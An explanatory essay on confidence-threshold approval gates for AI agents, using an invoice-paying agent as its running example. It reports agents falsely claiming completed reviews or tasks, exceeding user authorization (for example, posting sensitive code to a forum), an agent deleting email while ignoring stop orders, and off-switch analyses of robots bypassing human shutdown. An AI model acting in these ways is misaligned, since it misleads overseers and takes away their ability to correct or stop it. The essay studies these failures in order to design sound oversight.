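Even the 84 percent figure overstates the model's performance. The test used cost ratios from 2 to 50, which correspond to thresholds from 0.50 to 0.98. At thresholds of 0.50 or 0.98, an invented accuracy of 80 percent usually leads to the right choice, as would a wide range of other figures. At a cost ratio of 4, the exact figure matters, and there the model was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a coin toss.

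So the model had learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right. The company would have to use its own records to supply the agent's accuracy on an invoice, and if it can do that, it can apply the rule with a line of ordinary code instead of the model.

### What a constant bias does

Suppose every score is too high by the same amount, *μ*. The agent asks when *p* + *μ* < *τ*, which is the same as asking when

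*p* < *τ* − *μ*

If the invoice agent's scores are 0.03 too high, its threshold of 0.96 works like one of 0.93. A payment with a true probability of 0.94 gets a score of 0.97 and goes through with an expected loss of $3, although a review would have cost only $2. If the scores are 0.03 too low, the threshold works like one of 0.99. The clerk then reviews a payment with a true probability of 0.98, spending $2 to avoid an expected loss of $1. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

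The company is more likely to notice when scores are too low, because the clerk's queue fills with good invoices and she'll probably complain. When scores are too high, she has fewer invoices to review and so less reason to complain.

If the company knows the bias, it can correct for it by setting the threshold at 0.99. This stops working when the bias is large, because scores can't go above 1. If scores are 0.05 too high, every payment with a true probability of 0.95 or more gets a score of 1, and no threshold can separate the doubtful ones from the nearly certain ones. A single correction also won't work for a model like GPT-5-mini, whose scores need to be raised for loans and lowered for comments.

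### Predicting success on long tasks

An agent that works for an hour has to estimate whether a long series of actions will end well. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). After one agent wrote a fix, a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the probability that it worked.

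| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The scores' poor ranking of fixes, shown in the last column, is a bigger problem for a gate than their overconfidence. Rescaling the GPT scores cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but couldn't improve their order, so a successful fix still outscored a failed one only 58 percent of the time. Once calibrated, scores like these mostly sit near the average success rate of 35 percent, so a threshold of 0.96 would send practically every fix to a person.

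For all three models, estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished fix makes the reviewing agent more confident because it looks plausible. Telling that agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad fixes, which rescaling could have achieved with less computation. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for bad fixes, but that difference could also be chance.

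Asking for a person's help when confidence dropped during the work would have done little good here. Claude's confidence estimates fell during 97 percent of its tasks, and they fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports earlier experiments that found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, which grew more confident as they worked but no better at judging their chances of success. The researchers also offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but as with the fine-tuned Qwen model, the estimates were wrong, staying above 50 percent even after repeated failures.

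*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o, reports more encouraging results. Estimates of whether a task was feasible reached an AUROC of about 0.89 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap between these results and less encouraging ones, because a mix of easy and nearly impossible tasks is easier to rank than uniformly hard tasks.

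Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated these two abilities. The study trained a small model on simulated household chores, text games and online shopping, and at every step the model stated its confidence *c* that it would finish the task. The reward for that statement was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honest estimates. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and stating 1 earns only 0.70.

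With training on recorded attempts, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of that gain came from simple cues, since a formula using only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86. In live tests on household tasks, the trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing failing from successful attempts at the same task. An invoice agent with this ability could flag handwritten invoices as hard and send them all to the clerk, but it couldn't reliably pick out the ones it had misread.

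Calibrated scores for single steps don't solve the problem either. Suppose the invoice agent reads the invoice correctly 90 percent of the time, matches it to the right order 90 percent of the time, and gives each step a score of 0.9. If the errors are independent, both steps are right for 81 percent of payments. If a misread invoice is always the cause of a wrong match, the errors fall on the same payments, and both steps are right for 90 percent. If the errors never coincide, both are right for 80 percent. With ten steps scored at 0.99, the share of payments with every step right could be anywhere from 90 percent, well below the company's threshold, to 99 percent, well above it.

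Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors cluster within real agent runs. They also found that averaging over all stages of a run can hide overconfidence that appears only late, when an agent is more likely to do something final.

### Agents that report work they didn't do

A score may also rest on the agent's own account of its work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, each small enough for the model to take in at once. In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about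 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

A payment agent with this habit could report that it had matched an invoice to its purchase order even if it never opened the order. A score based on that report would count a check that never happened. The software's log of which files the agent opened is better evidence, and the company can collect it without asking the agent.

Robots have the same problem. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9 percent. The agents often already had evidence of the failure. A check that used only the last camera frames the agent had received recognized 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's.

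*CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot-control test, found that OpenAI's Astra reported failure in 70 percent of its failed attempts, while two systems using Anthropic's Opus did so in 36.8 and 29.3 percent. Some of the Opus systems' other failed attempts ended without any report, rather than with a false claim of success.

### The same model on different questions

A model's calibration depends on the cases it is tested on. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions about spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts the models could not have known. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence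 each time.

The same two models look much worse on a harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article about a set of 2,500 expert questions, reports February 2026 calibration errors of 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures use a different measure from the earlier ones, so the two sets aren't directly comparable, but a typical gap of about 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is very large.

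The way the questions were chosen probably explains much of this. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), several leading models had to get a question wrong before reviewers would consider it. That selects for questions that models get wrong, including many that they get wrong with high confidence. A company can also misjudge its agent by testing it on an unrepresentative sample. The scores will look very poor if it tests the agent on the invoices behind last year's mistakes, and excellent if it uses routine electricity bills.

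Newer models still often answer when they should decline. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize declining. The two figures imply that the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, so it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share is only 4 percent. However, a model that knows little can also reach a low share by declining often. The share for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is 8 percent.

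Companies will have to do most of this measuring themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also note that training a raw language model to be an assistant tends to make its calibration worse, even when it makes its answers more accurate.

### When the cases change after deployment

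A gate that passes every test can still go wrong when the cases change. Suppose fraud doubles the share of wrong payments from 5 to 10 percent, and the new wrong payments look just like the old ones to the agent. Payments scored 0.96 used to include 24 right ones for each wrong one. They now include about 11, so only 92 percent are right. The agent still ranks payments as well as before, so the company can repair the gate by raising the threshold to about 0.98.

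New kinds of mistakes are harder to deal with. If criminals start sending invoices that copy a real supplier's layout, order numbers and prices, the fakes may score as high as genuine invoices. If they do, the scores can't discriminate between the two, and only a threshold that sends nearly every payment to review will catch the fakes.

Replacing the model can also change what a score means, even if the invoices stay the same. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) took a program that predicts early in a run whether an agent will succeed and applied it to different agents on the same set of tasks. When it predicted success, it was right 78 percent of the time for GPT-5-mini and every time for Gemini 3 Pro. Moving to a larger model from the same family carries the same risk. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured an implicit threshold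 of 56 percent for the small Qwen model and 81 percent for the large one, so an upgrade could change how often the system asks for approval even if no one changes a setting.

The gate makes such changes hard to detect. The clerk's decisions show how accurate the scores are below 0.96, but payments above it go through without review, and a supplier who gets paid twice may never mention it. Someone has to check a random sample of the payments the agent made alone to find out whether a score of 0.97 is still as reliable as it was in testing.

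## What a confidence threshold leaves under human control

A company that sets its own threshold and employs its own clerk seems to be in charge of its invoice agent. A short argument suggests that it controls much less than it seems to:

1. A person sets the threshold.
2. The system's confidence score decides which actions fall below it.
3. A wrong action with a high score therefore goes ahead without anyone seeing it.
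4. People control what a system does only if they have some influence over those wrong actions too.
5. So a confidence threshold, on its own, gives people control only over the doubts that the system registers.

The argument is about a threshold "on its own" because most of the good objections add something to the threshold. A numerical example makes the argument easier to judge.

### Two agents with 100 requests each

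Suppose two companies use different invoice agents, A and B. Each agent proposes 1,000 payments a day, 50 of them wrong, and each company sets its threshold so that its clerk gets 100 approval requests a day. Those requests include 45 of the 50 wrong payments from Agent A, but only 5 of the 50 from Agent B.

| | Agent A | Agent B | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong payments the clerk sees | 45 | 5 | 0 |
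| Wrong payments nobody sees | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Daily cost if the clerk catches every mistake she sees | $450 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| Daily cost if she catches 40 percent | $1,800 | $2,600 | $2,500 |

Both clerks have five hours of work and the power to reject a payment, but A's clerk can stop 90 percent of the mistakes and B's clerk can stop only 10 percent. B's company would do just as well to pick 100 payments at random, because a tenth of the payments contains, on average, a tenth of the mistakes. If B's clerk catches only 40 percent of the mistakes she sees, the company would save money by dropping her review.

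The clerks' records don't make the problem obvious. B's clerk rejects 5 requests in 100, just as she would if B made only five mistakes a day and flagged all of them. The clerk's manager might be pleased that she rejects requests far less often than A's clerk does.

Neither clerk controls the 900 payments she doesn't see, and A is the better agent. The influence A's company has over those 45 mistakes therefore depends on A's scores. If a new version of the model scored payments the way B does, the company would lose most of that influence, even though nobody had changed the threshold or the clerk's powers.

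### What a company can add to the threshold

Instead of relying only on the agent's score, the company could buy a separate fraud-detection model and send the clerk whatever it flags. She could then see a wrong payment even if the agent had scored it with high confidence. If the new model flags 60 percent of wrong payments regardless of the agent's score, it will catch 27 of the 45 mistakes that B's clerk never sees. Neither model flags the other 18, so the argument's conclusion now applies to the two models together. The 60 percent may also be optimistic, because a forged invoice that gets past the agent could well get past another model that reads the same document.

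A separate scorer may also lack the information it needs. *Same Action, Different Justification* compares pairs of agent runs that end in the same irreversible action, where only one run had proper authorization. Language models given only the action's type, target and parameters could tell the two apart when the user's intent was visible. They almost never could when that depended on whether the action fell within the agent's delegated authority, or whether anyone could verify the chain of instructions behind it. In the latter case, they mostly let the unauthorized action through.

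A more direct answer is to list actions that always require approval, such as payments over the company's $10,000 limit. Those actions go to the clerk even when the system is confident and wrong. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about thresholds alone.

Someone still has to foresee which kinds of action belong on the list, and something has to recognize each action when it comes up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The program then applies the user's rule for that consequence: allow, ask or never. It asks the user when the model has low confidence in a label, but it can still apply the wrong rule when the model is confident in a wrong label. The model's main label matched the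 human one for 90 percent of 100 unfamiliar tools, a set that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones.

Yan also tested how people use such rules, this time with labels checked in advance. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent that took 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of these were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. One group approved or rejected each action, another left the review to a model, and a third set one rule for each of four kinds of consequence.

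The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action, and 14.5 points less than the model. A list of rules can guarantee that a person sees an action, but the person may still approve it.

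The company can also change the threshold. It could send every payment to the clerk whenever it was willing to pay for the reviews, so in a sense it has control over all of them. A smaller increase helps only if there are mistakes between the old threshold and the new one. If B's 45 unseen mistakes are spread evenly over the other 900 payments, the clerk will find five of them in 100 more requests, which would cost $200 and avoid $250 in losses.

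The company also has to realize that the threshold is too low, but B's manager sees five rejections a day and has no particular reason to change anything.

Few people would say that a finance director loses control of the books by not reading every payment a human bookkeeper makes. The director can still check a sample of payments, halt a payment run, recover money and replace the bookkeeper, and each of these powers gives some influence over mistakes the bookkeeper made with complete confidence. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the argument asks too much in saying that control requires such influence. A company with the same powers over its agent controls more than the actions the agent is unsure about, but the extra control comes from those powers rather than from the threshold.

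Someone has to find a mistake before it can be undone. Suppose B's company finds a quarter of the 45 wrong payments that went through unseen and recovers 80 percent of the money from the ones it finds. It gets back $450 of the $2,250 it lost. Deleting a database or publishing a secret might be impossible to undo.

Interrupting an agent is harder still, because someone has to notice a problem as it happens and have a way to step in. Feng and colleagues describe a level of autonomy at which users can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over the work. A pause button is useful only if the agent, or the software around it, stops when someone presses it.

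### The off-switch game

Unlike most software, a capable agent that pursues a goal might have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when such an agent would prefer to let a person decide whether to switch it off.

In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what the human wants. It is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which may be negative. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

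| Robot's choice | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that she will refuse, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average (0.6 × 30), so Rob should ask.

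The difference of 8 is the harm that Alice's refusal prevents, because 40 percent of the time the hotel would have been worth −20 to her on average. Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, which makes him 90 percent sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by 0.5. If Rob were certain that she would like it, asking would prevent no harm and have no advantage.

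When Rob's best guess is that he should act, the benefit of asking is the probability that the action is bad multiplied by the average harm if it is. The invoice company compares the same quantity, (1 − *p*) × $50, with the cost of a review. In the game, asking has no downside, so Rob should ask if he has any doubt. If answering caused Alice one unit of annoyance, Rob should still ask when he is 60 percent sure but book without asking when he is 90 percent sure. Once asking has a downside, the robot's reason to defer becomes a confidence threshold, with the same gap, because a robot that is wrong and certain has no reason to ask.

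The result also depends on Rob treating Alice's answer as information about what she wants. If Rob thought that she approved 60 percent of hotels at random, Rob would learn nothing from being switched off, and waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, which is worse than booking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that waiting is optimal for a robot certain of the human's preferences only if the human always chooses correctly. If the human might wrongly stop a good action, the robot does better by acting. This isn't always bad. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving.

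Making the robot extremely uncertain would cause it to defer a great deal but do little of use, because it couldn't tell which actions were worth proposing. According to their analysis, the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. So designers have to get the robot's confidence right, and an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

### Objections to the off-switch result

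Neth raises the most damaging objection by allowing Alice to give a misleading answer now and then. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Let *ε* be the probability that her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. When Rob is 90 percent confident, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − *ε*) × 45 − 0.1 × *ε* × 5

which simplifies to 40.5 − 41*ε*. Booking without asking is worth 40. So if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob should book without asking. When Rob is only 60 percent confident, the same calculation gives a limit of about 31 percent. The more confident the robot is, the smaller the human error that gives it a reason to bypass her.

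One can reply that a robot shouldn't defer to people who are often wrong. The invoice formula likewise calls for no reviews once the clerk's catch rate falls to 4 percent. Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally given its beliefs. But the game was meant to keep people safe even if designers couldn't specify the robot's goals correctly. If the robot's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about human preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

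The proof also assumes that the robot always values more information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something, because the evidence could mislead it. Exact updating on evidence takes too much computation for real systems, which can at best approximate it. An agent that allows for its own updating mistakes can sometimes have good reason to turn down free information.

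Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their model can learn about the human's preferences only from the human's use of the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the result applies only to an agent already trying to maximize a human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

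*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which there is a 10 percent chance that programmers have made an error in a robot's reward function, the formula by which it values outcomes. In half of those cases, the robot ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders she gives. The robot's uncertainty about her preferences doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't extend to the faulty part of the reward function.

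In Carey's next version, the only change is that the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order regardless of what it calculates. The human can now get 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. Carey concludes that unless designers can rule out such errors, the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button." But the loss returns if the robot can choose a course of action that leaves nobody able to press the button.

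Existing invoice agents probably don't reason like the robot in these games, but the results are still relevant to designing an approval gate for them. If the gate relies on the agent to ask for approval, it works only as well as the agent's reasons for asking. A gate in separate software can hold a payment even when the agent is sure about it.

### Being right and being permitted

An action can be correct and still lack the user's permission, as with the payment to the supplier in dispute. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that carry out a harmless request but also delete unrelated files or rewrite settings the user never mentioned.

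In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions. They collected 44 documented cases and used them to build AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. In each task, the agent could exceed its instructions but didn't need to do so to finish. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs.

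The agents overreached in 19.2 percent of runs. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and suggested consulting a forum. The agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account and then reported the correct fix, so a grader who checked only the answer would have given it full marks.

The agent overreached in 19.1 percent of the 6,327 runs in which it completed the task, almost the same share as in all runs. Even a perfect prediction of task success would therefore have been almost no help in predicting whether the agent would stay within its instructions, and a confidence score based on task success has the same limitation.

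Two other plausible warning signs were little better at predicting overreach. Agents overreached in 17.9 percent of runs when doing so caused direct harm and 20.8 percent when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A gate triggered only by harmful actions would therefore miss much of the overreach. Increasing reasoning effort had almost no effect on the overall rate. Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overreach (23.5 percent) than malicious instructions planted in it (17.6 percent), so defenses against attackers won't be enough either.

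Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overreached in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't ask. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, agent software, reasoning effort and task type, but it doesn't prove that asking reduced overreach. The simulated user was also always available and programmed to refuse any overreach the agent proposed. A busy clerk might approve some of it. The benchmark counts only the kinds of overreach specified in advance for each task, so the true rate could be higher.

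If asking for approval helps, it matters whether agents can tell when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs designed to differ in a single feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see the result.

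In one pair of cases, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. In one case the agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other it proposes deleting the image permanently. Both actions would succeed, so an estimate of success gives no reason to treat them differently, but a careful assistant might want to check with the user before the permanent deletion.

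The usual way to grade such decisions is to count how often they match human judgments. Pochampally used a simple keyword rule to show that this can mislead. The rule selects a request for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, a request for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and action otherwise. It matched the majority judgment of three human annotators in 69.1 percent of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded in the intended direction in 22 to 34. A method can therefore score well while ignoring most of what should affect its decisions. The rule's score is little evidence about keyword rules in general, because Pochampally wrote it as a deliberate counterexample after seeing the scenarios.

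The models were most sensitive to whether the user had requested the action. When the instruction no longer called for it, they acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often, depending on the model. In 8 of the 12 pairs of this kind, however, most annotators would still have taken the unrequested action. People can evidently disagree about how far permission extends, which makes it hard to train an agent to stop at the right point.

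Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model paused for human input less often than it had when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose judgments had matched the annotators' most often, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. A company that relied on those judgments would have expected about eleven times as many pauses as it got when the model carried out the tasks.

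The experiment can't show what caused the drop in asking, because several things changed at once. The model no longer saw a proposed action, had to construct its own, and got no mention of permission, although it could ask a question at any time. The benchmark's human labels are also a weak reference, because they came from three computer science students who all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. On whether to act at all, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In addition, 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else. The size of any one effect is therefore uncertain, but the drop in asking doesn't depend on the annotators' labels and occurred in every model.

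The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy settled whether to act or ask. They were right at least 97 percent of the time, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. The invoice company would do well to tell its agent explicitly not to pay a supplier in dispute. However, these tests were short, and the rule was always in the model's context.

### An instruction is not an enforced gate

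In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the conversation record to fit the amount of text the model can handle. By her account, the agent lost her instruction in the process.

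The agent then began deleting her email. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, again at 6:02, and in capital letters at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages.

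Yue had given the kind of clear rule that models followed almost perfectly in Pochampally's tests. But the rule was only text in the model's input, so it could work only while the text was there and the model acted on it. An enforced gate is separate software between the model and the mailbox that holds every deletion until the user approves it, even if the model no longer has the instruction to ask. Yan cites the same incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

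Her attempts to stop the agent had the same weakness because they were also messages to the model. A stop control that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would have worked however the model responded. She would still have had to be watching to use it, and some of the email would already have been gone.

An enforced gate also has to cover every route to the action. OpenClaw was deleting email by typing commands, so a confirmation box in Yue's email app might never have appeared. This is the practical version of Carey's robot that avoids the place where someone can press its button. It is safer to restrict the account itself, for example by giving the agent permission to read and label messages but not delete them.

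The invoice company has the same choice between writing its threshold into the agent's instructions and enforcing it in the payment software. If the threshold is in the instructions, an agent that loses that instruction may pay every invoice without asking. If the payment software holds any payment that scores below 0.96, the gate still works when the agent forgets the threshold, although which payments it holds still depends on the score. The finance director's freeze doesn't need a score. If the payment software refuses every transfer to a supplier in dispute, the $700 invoice stays unpaid even at a confidence of 0.99, whether or not the agent remembers the dispute.

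## How often the system asks and how much work that creates

Every payment the gate holds is work for somebody. If a system proposes *N* actions a day, the expected number of approval requests is

*N* × *F*(*τ*)

where *F*(*τ*) is the request rate, the share of actions that score below the confidence threshold *τ*. If a tenth of the invoice agent's 1,000 payments score below 0.96, the clerk gets 100 requests, which take her five hours at three minutes each.

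A good agent is confident about most of what it does, so its scores crowd together near 1. The threshold often sits in the same crowded range, because a mistake usually costs much more than a review. Suppose the agent's scores are calibrated and half of them are 0.99 or higher. The clerk's day might then look like this at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Requests a day | Review time | Wrong payments among them |
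|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 100 | 5 hours | 40 |
| 0.97 | 150 | 7.5 hours | 41 |
| 0.98 | 250 | 12.5 hours | 44 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 25 hours | 48 |

Raising the threshold from 0.96 to 0.99 multiplies the requests by five, from 100 a day to 500. The 400 extra reviews cost $800 and find eight wrong payments, which would have cost the company $400. Requests can also increase when the threshold stays at 0.96. If a new version of the model scored every payment 0.02 lower, the clerk would get 250 requests a day instead of 100.

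### Long tasks

Paying an invoice is one action, but a coding agent may take 100 steps to finish a job, and any of them can trigger a request. If each step does so with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one request in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If an agent has a 2 percent chance of requesting approval at each step, a 100-step job has an 87 percent chance of being interrupted at least once. Half of these jobs will have stopped by step 35, so someone who starts the agent at bedtime will probably find it waiting in the morning with most of the work undone. An even chance of finishing without interruption requires a request rate of about 0.7 percent for a 100-step job and 0.07 percent for a 1,000-step job.

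Real requests probably aren't independent, since a confusing job is likely to produce several. An average of two requests per job could mean 20 requests in one job out of ten and none in the others, so 90 percent of jobs would finish without interruption. The reviewer's total work would be the same if the requests were spread evenly.

### Why most requests concern harmless actions

At a threshold of 0.96, the clerk gets 100 approval requests, 60 of them for payments that were already correct. At 0.99, she gets 500, and more than 450 are false alarms. The cost rule produces these false alarms by design, since about 24 in 25 payments that score just below 0.96 are correct.

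The share of requests that turn out to be mistakes falls sharply when mistakes are rare. The gate at 0.96 stops 40 of the 50 wrong payments, or 80 percent, and 60 of the 950 right ones, or about 6 percent. If the suppliers clean up their invoicing so that only five payments in 1,000 are wrong, and the gate still stops the same share of each kind, the clerk gets four wrong payments and 63 right ones. Mistakes then make up 6 percent of her requests, down from 40 percent, even though the gate is just as good at telling wrong payments from right ones.

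The numbers are more extreme for disasters. Suppose one command in 100,000 from a coding agent would destroy something important, and an approval gate stops 99 percent of those commands and only 1 percent of the harmless ones. Even with such an excellent gate, only about one request in 1,000 would concern a destructive command.

The number of approval requests also depends on whose standard of safety the gate uses. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions while playing three reviewers. It labeled 87 actions safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as the "cautious" one. A gate that requested approval for every action not labeled safe would make 38 requests with the pragmatic labels and 80 with the cautious ones.

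### One clerk's queue

The clerk works eight hours, or 480 minutes. A hundred requests take 300 of those minutes, so she seems to have plenty of time. But requests don't arrive at neat intervals, and some take longer than others, so a payment often has to wait while she finishes an earlier one. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a reviewer starts on a task:

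*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *s*

Here *ρ* is the share of her time that reviews take up, and *s* is the average length of a review. *v*, the variance of review length divided by the square of the average, measures how uneven the reviews are. If every review took exactly three minutes, *v* would be 0. Simple queue models use a *v* of 1, which makes the middle term disappear.

At 100 requests a day, *ρ* is 0.625 and the average wait is 5 minutes. At 150 requests, *ρ* is about 0.94 and the wait is 45 minutes, nine times as long. At 160 requests, reviews fill the whole day and the formula no longer gives a finite wait. At 250, the clerk finishes 160 and leaves 90 for the next morning, when another 250 start to arrive. By Friday evening, 450 payments are waiting, nearly three days' work.

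(These are long-run averages for requests that arrive at random. At 150 requests a day the queue takes many days to build up, so a clerk who started with an empty one would see shorter waits at first.)

Uneven reviews make the queue longer even if the clerk does no more work in total. Suppose nine reviews in ten take one minute, and the tenth takes 21 because she has to phone the supplier. The average is still three minutes, but *v* is now 4, and the wait at 100 requests a day rises from 5 minutes to 12.5 because every request that arrives during the phone call has to wait for it to end.

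### When the answer comes too late

Some approvals, such as paying an electricity bill, can wait an afternoon, but others have a deadline after which the person's answer makes no difference. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, includes this limit in its definition of escalation. Each rule that hands a decision to a person must state a reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo the action before doing so becomes harder or more expensive. If the expected wait for an answer is longer than the window, the oversight doesn't work, however conscientious the reviewer is.

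The company can then add reviewers, escalate earlier, or block that kind of action. Adding reviewers works very well when the workload is near the limit of what they can handle. At 250 requests a day, one clerk has a backlog that never clears, while two clerks sharing a queue keep the average wait just under five minutes.

Besanson gives the example of a purchasing agent that must get approval for any order of €50,000 or more. The software holds the order and sends it to a group of managers, who have 10 minutes to approve, reject or change it. If nobody answers in time, the software denies the order. If it approved the order instead, orders would go through unreviewed whenever the managers were too busy to answer.

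Even if the average wait is shorter than the window, many requests can still time out, because waits vary a lot. If the invoice clerk had a ten-minute window and 100 requests a day, the average payment would get an answer in eight minutes, five in the queue and three in review, but about 29 percent of payments would time out. At 150 requests a day, about 81 percent would. In practice fewer would, because expired requests leave the queue and shorten it for the rest. A company that denies requests on timeout should therefore expect some good payments to fail regularly just because of the queue, and it should count them.

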